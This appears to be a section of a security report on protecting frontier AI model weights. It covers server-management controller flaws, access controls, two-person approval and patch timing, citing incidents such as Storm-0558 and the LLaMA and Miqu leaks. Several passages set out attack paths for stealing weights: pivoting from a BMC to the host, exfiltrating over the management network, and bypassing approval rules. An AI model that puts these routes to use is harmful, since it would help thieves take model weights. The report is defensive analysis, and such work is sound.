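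NVIDIA reported the flaws to AMI, which patched them. NVIDIA advises owners to keep BMCs on isolated networks, install updates, watch for changes in firmware and login behaviour, and ask suppliers how they build and test their firmware. It also wants buyers to demand the missing memory protections. Buyers of AI hardware may struggle to insist on these protections because, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out, they have few suppliers to choose from.

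### The AMI login bypass

In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed another flaw in MegaRAC, CVE-2024-54085, with a severity score of 10 out of 10. The BMC trusted requests from its own host, and the flaw let a sender elsewhere on the network disguise a request as one of these and gain full administrator powers without a password. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, an attacker could then install malware, alter firmware, restart servers endlessly or damage them permanently with excess voltage.

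AMI released a fix on 11 March 2025, but owners could not install it until their server's maker had built it into its own firmware, and installing it meant taking the server out of service. The Hacker News (2025) reported that HPE and Lenovo had updates ready, and that researchers had confirmed the flaw in HPE's Cray XD670, an Asus server and ASRockRack products. The Cray XD670 is a server for eight NVIDIA accelerators, so the flaw affected AI hardware. The US government's vulnerability database also lists nine NetApp products (NVD, *CVE-2024-54085*). Eclypsium says that AMD, Fujitsu, Gigabyte and Supermicro also use MegaRAC, though not every model they sold necessarily had the flaw.

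In March, nobody had evidence of attacks through the AMI BMC flaw. On 25 June, 106 days after AMI's fix, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of those that attackers are known to have exploited. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, and federal agencies had until 16 July to deal with it. The entry confirms that somebody used the flaw but gives no attacker or victim, so it is not evidence of an attack on an AI developer.

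### How many BMCs have weak logins

Many BMCs use a management protocol called IPMI, whose current version dates from 2004. IPMI requires a BMC to send a value derived from an account's password before the other side has proved that it knows the password. Anyone who receives the value can test guesses against it on their own computer, where failed guesses raise no alarm. Researchers published this weakness in 2013. No update can remove it without breaking the protocol, so the remedy is to switch IPMI off or use passwords too long to guess.

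Two research teams measured the problem in 2026. Mitchell (2026), in *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces*, reports the security firm Lava's count of interfaces on the public internet, including types used in AI datacentres. About two thirds of them gave out the password-derived value. Moore found 40,634 devices that answered IPMI requests from the internet, of which 59 per cent did so. He also scanned corporate networks from the inside:

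| Share of all management devices that answered | Public internet (125,430) | Corporate networks (130,448) |
|---|---|---|
| Open to an attacker with no login, through flaws already known | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| The same, including flaws Moore's team discovered | 22.9% | 29.2% |
| Gave a stranger a password-derived value | 18.6% | 47.4% |

About 28,000 of the internet devices were decoys set up by researchers and defenders. Leaving them out would raise the three internet figures to roughly 2.5, 29 and 24 per cent, which would close the gap in the second row but not in the others. Moore thinks attackers and defenders have already weeded out many of the weakest devices on the internet. Nobody has done the same inside corporate networks, where an intruder who got in through a VPN gateway would look. A new AI datacentre may well do better than these networks, but its operators cannot assume so.

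Moore's team confirmed 123 new findings across 31 vendors. Most require a valid login, but four chains of flaws on three vendors' products do not. The team used AI language models heavily, processing 38 billion tokens in a month, and a well-funded attacker could presumably search the same firmware this way. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists Dell, HPE, Supermicro and AMI products among those affected, along with OpenBMC, an open-source firmware. According to Moore, the largest cloud companies also use OpenBMC. They can inspect and repair that code themselves instead of waiting for AMI, but they are still exposed to these flaws even when they write or adapt their own BMC firmware.

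### From one BMC to the weights

Suppose an intruder controls the BMC of one accelerator server. The BMC has no copy of the weights, so the intruder would first have to take over the host, for example by restarting it from a virtual disk. The restart clears the accelerators' memory and takes the server out of service for several minutes. In a cluster of thousands of servers, where machines fail every day, staff may not investigate a single restart. The intruder's software would then have to fetch the weights from storage using the server's usual credentials.

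Some BMCs can read part of the host's memory while it runs, as researchers demonstrated on HPE and Dell controllers in 2019. An attacker who uses this access is less likely to be noticed. Weights in use are mostly in the accelerators' own memory, but the host's memory may contain passwords and encryption keys. Operators can configure many servers to restrict which components may read that memory, and confidential computing keeps it encrypted.

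The intruder might also move from the first BMC to others. Servers bought in one batch tend to have the same firmware, and staff often give them the same password. In a hall of 1,000 servers, an intruder who recovers one BMC password can log in to all 1,000 if the password is shared, but only one if each server has its own.

Unique passwords must also be long. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Server Management Interfaces Are Exposing Passwords To Anyone* (2026) reports that Lava could recover the unique factory passwords of some HPE and Supermicro servers in an hour or less. One series of HPE passwords has only eight digits, so a single graphics chip can try all 100 million possibilities in seconds. IPMI accepts passwords of up to 20 characters, and 20 random letters and digits allow about 7 × 10³⁵ possibilities, far too many to try. Even a strong password doesn't protect against a flaw like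 CVE-2024-54085.

An intruder who wants lasting access will try to alter the BMC's firmware. Signed firmware is meant to prevent this, because the device installs an update only if it carries the maker's valid cryptographic signature. Moore found one product that checked signatures with a key an attacker could replace, and another that accepted unsigned settings files and ran instructions from them at start-up. Supermicro's first fix for a faulty signature check was incomplete. The check is more reliable when done by a separate chip that the BMC cannot rewrite. Even then, it stops only lasting changes, and an intruder with a BMC login can still use the ordinary remote console.

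Attestation, in which a server proves what software it is running before it receives the decryption key, could protect the weights at the last step. A server started from an intruder's virtual disk would fail the check and receive only encrypted weights. However, the NSA and CISA list the common form of attestation, which relies on a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), among the measures that do not deal with a compromised BMC. The TPM may record how the host started without recording anything about the BMC. Attestation therefore has to cover the BMC's firmware too, and even then a check at start-up will miss a BMC that an intruder takes over afterwards.

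### The management network as a second way out

A cap on the main network would not count weights that a thief sent out through the management network, the out-of-band route on IAPS's list. Some operators also give the management network its own internet link so that engineers can still get in when the main connection fails. That link may bypass the main firewalls.

The management network is slow, but that only partly protects the weights. A BMC's network port commonly runs at 1 gigabit per second, so moving 1 TB at full speed would take

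8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds

or a little over two hours. The BMC's small processor would probably manage much less. At 10 megabytes per second, the transfer would take about 28 hours. A thief with many BMCs could divide the file among them until the outside link became the limit. The text console is another matter, since at a common speed of 115,200 bits per second a terabyte would take nearly three years.

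This route is easier to close than the one through the serving network, because management systems have little reason to send anything outside. Sensor readings can go to a collector in the same building, and firmware updates come in from outside. A developer can block nearly all outbound connections from the management network without customers noticing.

### Does a separate management network solve the problem?

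Many operators would answer most of the above by saying that their BMCs are on a separate network. If the separation is real, an intruder who controls an office laptop cannot send anything to a BMC, so its flaws and weak passwords hardly matter in that case.

Network segmentation fails against an intruder who already controls an accelerator server. A host can usually send commands to its own baseboard management controller (BMC) through the motherboard, and many BMC models accept them with administrator privileges without requiring a password. This lets staff reset a BMC from the server itself, but it also lets an intruder move from the host to its BMC, and from there onto the management network, without crossing a firewall. According to the summary of Moore's talk, the PCIe bus, which connects a server's internal components, acts as a bridge that defeats network segmentation.

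Operators can close this path by disabling the host's channel to the BMC. Blocking it only in the host's operating system is weaker, because an intruder with administrator rights on the host can undo the block. According to Moore, companies that rent out whole physical servers already disable the channel, because their customers have full control of the host. In 2019 Eclypsium showed that a customer could leave altered BMC firmware on a rented server that would remain there for the next customer.

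Separating the BMCs from one another also helps. If each one can exchange traffic only with a central management server, an intruder on one BMC cannot directly attack its neighbours. This makes the central server more attractive to attackers, since it must be able to log in to all of them.

On some servers, the BMC can share the host's network port. This puts the BMC on the production network, behind rules written for the host, even if the network diagram shows it as separate. An administrator can switch the BMC between the shared port and its own with a command. Moore recommends using only dedicated ports.

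An administrator's workstation can also connect the two networks. If she reads mail on the laptop she uses to manage BMCs, an intruder who takes it over through a malicious attachment can reach both networks. Firewalls between the networks won't stop this, because they have to let her laptop through. Moore's other 2026 talk, *Mind the Gap*, described technicians' laptops as one of several overlooked bridges. Using a separate workstation with no mail or web browsing to manage BMCs removes the bridge but is less convenient, and someone who steals her credentials may still be able to use them elsewhere.

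A separate management network is worth having because it keeps out the largest group of possible attackers, those who control neither a server nor an administrator's machine. But the state agencies most likely to want a frontier model's weights will probably try to take control of one or the other.

### Official advice and the top-tier proposal

The agencies' 2023 guidance begins with inexpensive measures. Owners should change the default passwords, give each administrator a separate account, put BMCs on an isolated network and limit which machines may connect to them. A BMC that needs internet access to download an update should have it only for that download. Owners should also maintain unused BMCs, since someone may connect one by accident. Neal Ziring, technical director of NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said that defences for these controllers are "frequently overlooked" (NSA, 2023).

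Other parts of the guidance matter more for protecting model weights. The agencies advise regularly inspecting BMC firmware for unexpected changes, and placing sensitive work on hardware that can check both the BMC's firmware and the host's. An AI developer can require this capability when buying new servers, which is far easier than adding it later. The advice on updates now looks too relaxed. The guidance suggests checking for them monthly or quarterly, but in 2025 CISA gave federal agencies only three weeks to deal with CVE-2024-54085, so an agency that checked quarterly could have missed the deadline.

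Moore puts more weight on limiting what a BMC will respond to, and his first two recommendations are to turn off IPMI and disable the host's channel to the BMC. Both deserve priority wherever the hardware allows them because they remove a route completely, while a password or an update only makes it harder to use. An operator may first have to replace some older management tools that depend on IPMI.

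The Foundation for American Innovation proposes treating the entire management plane as a "Tier-0" network. In corporate security, Tier 0 means the systems that control all the others, such as the server that manages logins. Operators give these systems the strictest protection and never let less trusted machines administer them. For an AI datacentre, the proposal includes isolating management networks, hardening access to BMCs, monitoring where possible, vetting firmware suppliers and setting update rules that match the sensitivity of the site.

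Under this approach an operator would protect a BMC according to what it controls, so a chip worth a few dollars on a server that can load a frontier model would get the same protection as the company's login system. The Foundation wants operators to start from a US government catalogue of security controls, NIST SP 800-53, and document where accelerator fabrics and management networks need something different. NIST, the standards institute that maintains the catalogue, has begun similar work. In July 2026 it published a draft threat analysis of AI infrastructure, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), and took comments until 25 September.

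The Foundation's analysis concerns training datacentres with one owner and one tenant, where the same company can set every rule. A developer that rents its servers usually doesn't control their BMCs. It would have to write these requirements into its contract and obtain evidence from the provider that it is meeting them, such as attestation results that cover BMC firmware.

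## Access controls: who and what may reach the weights

Firewalls and separate management networks limit which machines can connect to each other, while access controls limit what a person or program can do once connected. Access controls matter most against an intruder with a stolen login, who can pass through the network edge as a member of staff.

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation determines what that person or program may do. Custody is the ability to take a copy away. A chatbot customer authenticates with a password and is authorised to send questions, but never has custody of the weights. A researcher who downloads the weights has custody, and closing her account afterwards does not remove her copy.

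Weights suit access controls better than most secrets do. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a developer can centralise weights on secured servers, whereas know-how exists in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Every stray copy reduces that advantage, so under RAND's SL2 benchmark weights stay off laptops and the developer prevents or searches for copies that break the rules. At SL3 the weights are in a few centrally managed stores, and researchers cannot make their own copies.

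### Proving who is asking

A fake login page can collect a password and a six-digit code and pass both to the real site within seconds. Login keys that follow the FIDO standard prevent this. Each is a small device that holds a private cryptographic key, and the real site holds the matching public key. At each login, the site sends a random number, and the device signs it together with the web address the browser is visiting. A fake site has a different address, so the real site rejects any signature made there.

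RAND accepts codes sent by text message at SL1 but requires hardware keys at SL2 for anything sensitive, including editing the code and settings that protect the weights. Staff must use the key again for each such action, or at least whenever a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since they last used it.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen login is useful. A password may work for years, while a temporary credential may expire within the hour. At SL3, RAND recommends that nobody have persistent access, so staff have to renew their permissions periodically. An hour can still be long enough for a theft, since a terabyte takes about 13 minutes to transfer over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Expiry therefore does little against a thief who is ready to use a fresh credential, though it protects well against one who finds an old credential in a backup.

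Many requests to read weights come from programs, which often run when nobody is present to touch a hardware key. They need machine identities, which are accounts that belong to a server, program or job. Engineers have often given such accounts a permanent password stored in a settings file, where anyone who can read the file can use it. It is safer for the cluster's software to issue each job its own credential when it starts, valid only for the files the job needs and only until it ends. Separate identities also let an investigator see in the logs which job read which weights.

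### Storm-0558: a stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, a China-linked hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service, at 22 organisations and in more than 500 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel that investigated major cyber incidents.

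The attack relied on the way services keep users logged in. After a successful login, an identity service gives the user's browser a token, a short piece of data that identifies the user. The identity service signs the token with a private key. The mail server isn't involved in the login, so it checks the signature with the matching public key and opens the mailbox if the signature is valid.

Storm-0558 had obtained one of Microsoft's private signing keys, created in 2016. The group could use it to write and sign a token in any user's name. A forged token skips the login page, so the group did not have to guess a password or defeat a hardware key.

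Microsoft had planned to retire the stolen key in March 2021, but it was still replacing consumer keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after the manual process was linked to a major outage. No automatic alert warned staff that an old key was still active. The key was also meant to work only for consumer mail, but Microsoft had started listing the public keys for consumers and organisations in one place without adequately updating its token-checking software to distinguish between them. As a result, the mail service accepted a token for a government mailbox that was signed with a consumer key.

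The victims' own firewalls couldn't help, since the mail was on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft found no evidence of a breach in the perimeter of its signing system. By the time the Board reported, Microsoft had pursued 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer, but still did not know how or when the key was stolen. It had said in September 2023 that the key had probably leaked in a file saved after a software crash. It never found such a file with the key in it, but did not correct the statement until March 2024.

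Microsoft lacked the logs that might have shown the theft, so the absence of evidence doesn't prove that the perimeter held. Even a perfect perimeter around the mail system would have let the forged tokens through, because they looked like those of legitimate users. Weights are hard to steal because they are large, but the signing keys that control access to them are a few kilobytes at most and don't have that protection.

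The State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June. It had paid extra for a log of which applications opened which mailboxes, and its staff had written a rule to flag unusual combinations. According to the Board, few if any other victims had bought that log. The intruders had not logged in, so a record of what each account did was more useful here than a record of logins.

An AI developer whose weight storage accepts signed tokens has the same weakness. A thief with the signing key could forge a token in the name of an approved training job. The Board recommends replacing keys automatically and often, perhaps monthly, and limiting what each key can open. For weights, that limit would mean a signing key that works only for the weight store.

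The Board also recommends stateful tokens, which the issuer records in a database when it creates them. A service that checks the database will reject a forged token even if its signature is valid. After an intrusion in 2009, Google rebuilt its identity system to rely on such tokens as far as possible. Keeping the signing key in isolated hardware makes it harder to copy. Neither measure stops an intruder who controls the identity service and can make it issue a genuine, recorded token, so the weight store also needs its own checks.

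### LLaMA and Miqu: weights that left with permission

In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted the files online for anyone to download. The largest model had 65 billion parameters, which take up 130 GB at two bytes each, small enough to store on a laptop.

In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu that performed unusually well. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that can help trace a leak.

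Stronger authentication would not have prevented either leak, because the companies had knowingly given people copies of the weights and only a licence or contract barred those people from sharing them. These cases are weak evidence about how well a developer can guard a model that it never hands over. They are more relevant to a developer that lets a customer run a frontier model on the customer's own machines. Unless the customer's hardware keeps the weights encrypted and releases only the model's answers, the developer is relying on every customer employee who can read the file not to share it.

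The closest later case is the October 2026 theft at Fireworks AI, though that intruder had no permission. The intruder reached customers' secrets and training datasets as well as the incomplete weights, according to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). Fireworks revoked and replaced credentials and service accounts (accounts used by programs), removed unnecessary privileges and tightened access to its storage. These remedies suggest that some accounts had more access than they needed, but they don't establish which account the intruder used to open the weights.

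Access rules can also fail by accident. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reported that in March 2026 a default setting in Anthropic's publishing system left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to the public. They included drafts about an unreleased model but, as far as the article shows, no weights. Weight storage should deny everyone access by default, so that a forgotten setting doesn't expose the weights.

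### Using weights without being able to copy them

Researchers need to run and adjust models, but most of their work doesn't require a copy of the weights. At SL3, RAND says even authorised staff should use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and it proposes three ways to do this.

With the first, staff can use only functions that the security team has approved. To serve customers, they need a function that takes text and returns tokens. A researcher fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular purpose) would get two more functions, but never the weights. One runs data forward through the model and returns the final layer's results. The other takes gradients, the numbers that indicate how a change in those results would affect the error, and returns the gradients for the original input.

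The security team must also consider what someone could do by calling a function repeatedly. Even if a function returns only one chosen weight per call, a program that called it a million times a second could copy a trillion weights in under 12 days. RAND warns that letting an engineer choose any formula for measuring the model's error is also unsafe, because the results can reveal the weights.

The second way lets researchers run any code near the weights but strictly limits how much data can come out. The third puts them in a room with an isolated network, and no storage device may enter or leave the room. Both allow more kinds of research than a fixed set of functions does, and they depend on physical or network limits as well as permissions.

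Letting researchers use the model without being able to copy its weights is probably the most valuable of RAND's access measures, because it still works after authentication has failed. An intruder who steals a researcher's login can use the model but not copy the weights. The measure is also disruptive. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their internal workings needs full access to the weights, and so satisfies none of the three options.

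### Approval by two people

Under two-person approval, one employee requests a sensitive action and another must agree before the system carries it out. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires two-person approval for changes to sensitive code. Each full copy of the weights, for example to open a new datacentre, needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

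The protection depends on how many people qualify. Suppose an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of taking over any one employee's account, independently of the others, and any two members of a group can approve an action together:

| People in the group | Chance of taking over at least one account | Chance of taking over at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |

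A second approver reduces the risk to a ninth or less of its original level in a group of 20, but leaves more than a third of it in a group of 100. These group sizes come from RAND's SL3 limits, which allow at most 20 people to be able to copy the weights, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 to run their own code under an output limit.

Real accounts are not independent, because a flaw in software that every laptop runs could give an attacker many of them at once. The last column would then be too optimistic. A colleague who approves requests without reading them also adds no protection.

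The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND argues that interfaces that prevent copying ease this conflict, because someone who can only use the weights poses less risk than someone who can read them.

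### A training job that must read every weight

A job that continues a model's training has to read all the weights and write new versions of them. The access system should approve it, but hardware keys and short-lived credentials don't limit what the job can do with the weights once it has access. The files it saves during training can be several times the size of the weights, which could help a thief hide a stolen copy in the job's ordinary output.

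An intruder could therefore alter the job's code without changing the access rules. Two-person approval of code makes this harder, and at SL4 RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing a change to the weight interface and approving it. The delay gives colleagues a chance to notice if an attacker takes over two employees' laptops overnight and tries to push a change through. But reviewers mostly read their own company's changes, and training programs also use a lot of outside code. RAND thinks popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict SL4 review for this reason.

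A developer cannot deny the weights to a job that needs them, but it can control where the job sends data. The job's identity should carry permission to read one model, write to one protected store and connect to nothing else. A compromised job could still copy the weights into that store, but it couldn't send them to an outside machine.

### An administrator who can change the rules

An administrator without permission to read the weights may be able to grant it to herself. She may also be able to add a second account she controls to the list of approvers. She, or an intruder with her login, could then get around the two-person rule alone.

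Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, nobody should be able to bypass the approval of security-relevant code, for example by using a command in the review system that forces a change through or by editing the files directly. For the same reason, changes to the list of approvers, the identity service or the cloud provider's control software need two people, and nobody should administer more than one of them.

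Most companies keep an emergency account for when the approval system fails. Attackers will look for this account because it deliberately bypasses approval. A developer can split the account's credential between two people and set an alarm to go off whenever anyone uses it. At SL5, RAND goes further and forbids any way of recovering a lost encryption key for the weights, accepting that the encrypted data would be permanently lost.

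Logs help only if the administrator can't edit them. At SL4, RAND recommends protecting them in hardware, for example by sending them over a one-way link to a separate network. Logs don't prevent theft, and a copy that takes 13 minutes may finish before anyone reads them. The delay before a rule change takes effect is more useful for preventing theft because it gives colleagues time to object.

### A session that is already logged in

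An intruder who can't defeat a hardware key may wait until its owner has used it and then steal the resulting token. Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Storm-0558 used this method against Microsoft in 2021, after Microsoft had bought a networking company, Affirmed Networks, and given one of its engineers a corporate login. Microsoft believes the group had already compromised the engineer's device. The group stole a token and used it to enter Microsoft's network as the engineer. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion is connected to the 2023 attack but has no direct evidence.

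The remedy for token theft is a bound token, which works only with a private key that stays on the user's device, or only for a particular request. Amazon's cloud service has customers' software sign each request separately, so a thief who intercepts one can at most repeat the same action. The Cyber Safety Review Board writes that binding can eliminate token theft and replay, which is right for a thief who takes the token to another computer. An intruder who controls the engineer's laptop can still send requests from it, because the bound key is available there.

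Requiring another touch of the hardware key before each sensitive action makes it harder for an intruder to misuse an engineer's session. Malicious software can still wait for the engineer to approve something harmless and substitute its own request, unless a separate trusted screen shows what she is approving. Also requiring a colleague's approval from a different device makes a malicious request much harder to pass off as legitimate. An intruder cannot use the engineer's session to copy weights if her account has no means of copying them. Zero trust is also vulnerable to hijacked sessions, because it checks every request but may approve a malicious one that comes from the right person's laptop.

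### What developers say they have in place

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had activated its ASL-3 protections, the third level of its own safeguards scale. It described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The controls include two-party authorisation for access to model weights, stricter procedures for changing systems, and restrictions on which programs staff machines may run. In the accompanying report, Anthropic conceded that the first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect".

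Two-party authorisation matches one of RAND's main SL3 measures. The term does not specify whether a second person must approve each use of the weights or only the original grant of access. A stolen session is far more dangerous if only the grant needs approval. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined the ASL levels, did not require ASL-3 security to stop what it called sophisticated insiders, including staff who could request temporary access to systems that process weights. The administrator who can change the rules may well fall into that group. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is meant to stop disgruntled employees. Anthropic replaced that version of the Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026.

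In its best-known public description of its access controls, from June 2024, OpenAI said that more than one person had to approve access to storage holding research model weights, and that permissions for sensitive resources expired unless renewed. Both measures are in line with RAND's SL3, but they govern who gets access, so a researcher who has it may still be able to copy the weights.

Independent tests would be better evidence than either company's list. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for skilled outside testers who receive an employee's credentials and the system's code. At SL4, a team starts from the server that holds the weights and tries to get them out. Published results from such a test, even without technical details, would show whether the controls stop someone who is already logged in.

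## Patching: what it closes and what it leaves open

Firewalls, login systems and baseboard management controllers (BMCs) all run software, and a flaw in that software can let an attacker bypass its security checks. A patch changes the software to remove the flaw. The maker writes the patch and the operator installs it, often by loading a new version of the software and restarting the machine.

People often call three other responses "patching" too. A workaround leaves the faulty code in place but stops attackers from triggering it, for example by turning off the feature that contains it. A configuration change limits who can reach the faulty code. Eviction means finding an intruder who has already used the flaw, then removing their programs and replacing the credentials they could use to come back.

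A flaw in Palo Alto Networks firewalls in October 2026 let anyone with a login to the management interface take full control of the firewall. According to Help Net Security's *CISA flags exploited flaws in Palo Alto, Cisco and Ahsay products* (2026), the company released fixed versions and knew of no workaround, but said customers could reduce the risk by accepting management connections only from trusted internal addresses. That setting blocks strangers on the internet but not an intruder on an administrator's laptop, which has a trusted address. Neither the setting nor the patch removes an intruder who is already inside.

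### The exposure window

A flaw may sit in a product for years before anyone notices it. Then somebody finds it, attackers exploit it, the public learns of it, the maker releases a fix and the operator installs the fix, though not always in that order. When a researcher reports a flaw privately, the fix and the announcement usually come out together, and attackers then study the fix to work out what was wrong. With a zero-day, attackers exploit the flaw before the maker has released a fix.

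The exposure window is the time during which a flaw can be exploited on a given system. It starts when an attacker has a working exploit and ends when the operator installs the fix:

exposure window = wait for a fix + repair time

The wait for a fix runs from the first working exploit to the maker's release of a patch. Until then, the operator can only restrict access to the device, switch it off or rely on other defences. The repair time runs from the patch's release to its installation, and the operator controls most of it. If attackers have no working exploit until after the release, there is no wait for a fix, and the window of exposure opens on the day they get the exploit.

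In a hypothetical example, the maker of a VPN gateway releases a fix on 21 March. One operator installs it 30 days later, on 20 April, and another installs it within two days, on 23 March.

| When attackers first have an exploit | Exposure with a 30-day repair | Exposure with a 2-day repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March (a zero-day) | 50 days | 22 days |
| 24 March (three days after the fix) | 27 days | None |

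The operator that patches faster avoids all attacks from those who learn of the flaw only from its fix. Its repair time is 93 per cent shorter than the slower operator's, but its exposure to attackers who already had the zero-day is only 56 per cent shorter. They can still use the flaw for 22 days, which is more than enough for a theft that may take only minutes.

Zero-days also seem to be getting more common. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reported that the number attackers exploited before public disclosure rose 42 per cent in 2025.

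### How long repairs take

Most organisations are much closer to the slow operator. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* gives the main figures from Verizon's 2026 report, which draws on more than 13,000 organisations. Organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, up from 32 a year earlier. They fully patched only 26 per cent of these flaws, down from 38 per cent.

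The security company Qualys contributed data to that report. Its own account, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), puts the median time from detection to closure at nine days, which seems to contradict the 43 days. The likely explanation is that Qualys counts each affected copy of a program separately, while Verizon measures the time until an organisation has repaired its last copy. A company with 1,000 affected machines might fix 900 in the first nine days and then spend a month on the rest. An attacker needs only one of the remaining 100, so the longer figure is the better guide to the risk.

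Abbasi also reports that 35 per cent of affected copies had still not been fixed 28 days after their flaw joined the government's list, up from 27 per cent the year before. About 9 per cent, or 47 million copies, seemed unlikely ever to be fixed. Organisations fixed more flaws than in any earlier year, but the number of affected copies had grown nearly eightfold in four years. He concludes that only automatic repair can keep up. Qualys has an interest in that conclusion because it sells products for managing repairs, but the figures support the claim that extra effort alone hasn't been enough.

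The median organisation had 16 listed flaws to patch in 2025. If each stayed open for 43 days, about two would be open on an average day. If each were repaired in two days, more than 90 per cent of days would have no listed flaw open. These are rough estimates based on medians, and they exclude unlisted flaws.

Frontier AI developers don't appear to publish their repair times. They have newer equipment and more engineers than most of the organisations Verizon studied, so they probably make repairs faster on machines they run themselves. On rented machines, they depend on how quickly the provider acts.

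### How soon attacks begin

CrowdStrike (2026) reports that, from January to June, 88 per cent of the exploitation it observed of flaws with public exploit code took place within 48 hours of that code's release. The 48 hours are counted from the publication of a working demonstration, which may be days or weeks after the fix. The figure excludes flaws without public code and attacks CrowdStrike did not see. Several press accounts state the finding more broadly, saying that attackers used public exploit code within 48 hours in 88 per cent of cases in early 2026.

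The percentage is also a share of exploitation, so a few flaws that many people tried at once could account for much of it. CrowdStrike gives the example of a Linux flaw published with exploit code on 29 April 2026. Tests based on that code made up about 94 per cent of the events in the first 24 hours. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) reports that this year's edition counts automated attacks for the first time, which makes comparisons with earlier editions unreliable.

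Serious attackers can move just as fast. CrowdStrike linked some use of the same Linux flaw, a little over 20 hours after disclosure, to a Belarusian group, and saw two Chinese-linked groups attack a web application flaw within 24 hours. An operator that takes 43 days to repair such a flaw is exposed for nearly all of that time. Even a two-day repair may be too slow for internet-facing devices, so it is safer to block access until the fix is in place.

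### CISA's list and its deadlines

CISA keeps the government's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, the catalogue began in 2021 with an order to civilian agencies to fix listed flaws by set dates, though those that missed them faced no penalty. *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), a count by the IT firm KBY Technologies, found 324 additions by 27 November 2026, up from 224 in the same part of 2025. Cisco's entries rose from 7 to 22.

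On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced the old rules with Binding Operational Directive 26-04. Agencies now set each deadline by asking whether the flaw is on the list, whether strangers can reach the machine from a public network, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether success gives them total or partial control. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*, from a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, sets out all 16 combinations:

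| Automated attack? | Control gained | Listed, exposed | Listed, not exposed | Unlisted, exposed | Unlisted, not exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Total | 3 days + check | 3 days + check | 3 days | 60 days |
| Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Total | 3 days + check | 14 days | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days | Next major upgrade |

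The "check" is a forensic examination to find out whether someone has already broken in. CyberScoop reported that agencies had 180 days to start meeting these deadlines, which takes them to 7 December 2026. CISA has already been setting three-day limits for new entries.

The table is a large improvement on uniform deadlines, but it doesn't account for what a machine holds. Suppose the software on a server that stores model weights has an unlisted flaw that gives an attacker total control. Because the server isn't reachable from the internet, the fix is due within 60 days if attackers can automate the attack, and can otherwise wait for the next major upgrade. Meanwhile, an intruder who has already entered through a VPN gateway could use the flaw to take the weights. An AI developer could correct for this by treating every machine that can read weights as exposed, which would shorten those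 deadlines to 3 and 14 days.

A second weakness is that CISA's clock for listed flaws doesn't start until CISA lists them. Three serious flaws were all public by 21 October 2026:

| Product | Listed as exploited | Federal deadline | Days from 21 October to deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP, a language for web applications | 26 October | 29 October | 8 |
| Node.js, which runs many web services | By 6 November | 10 November | 20 |
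| Cisco Expressway, a gateway for calls and meetings | 20 November | 23 November | 33 |

The Expressway dates come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Cisco Expressway Flaw Exploited in Attacks*, which also includes the Moscow security firm F6's account of the first known attack. The intruders took over two internet-facing devices, used one to reach two more on the internal network, and prepared to search code repositories for credentials. F6 advised customers who could not update to let only trusted devices connect to the affected service, which they could have done in October.

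A flaw's presence on the list also doesn't prove that anyone has exploited it successfully. MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* notes that three days before the PHP flaws were listed, CrowdStrike had seen only probing and failed attempts. *CISA sets November 10 deadline for high-severity Node.js flaw* (Rojas, 2026) describes confirmed attacks on a flaw that could let an attacker corrupt a server's memory with malformed compressed data. A developer can use the list to decide what to fix first, but should count its patching time from the day the fix comes out. Abbasi found that the best-performing organisations already work this way.

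### What AI has changed

AI models can now find software flaws and write exploits for them, and both attackers and defenders use these models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to companies such as Cisco, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, and to maintainers of open-source software, so that they could fix their products before other developers had similar models.

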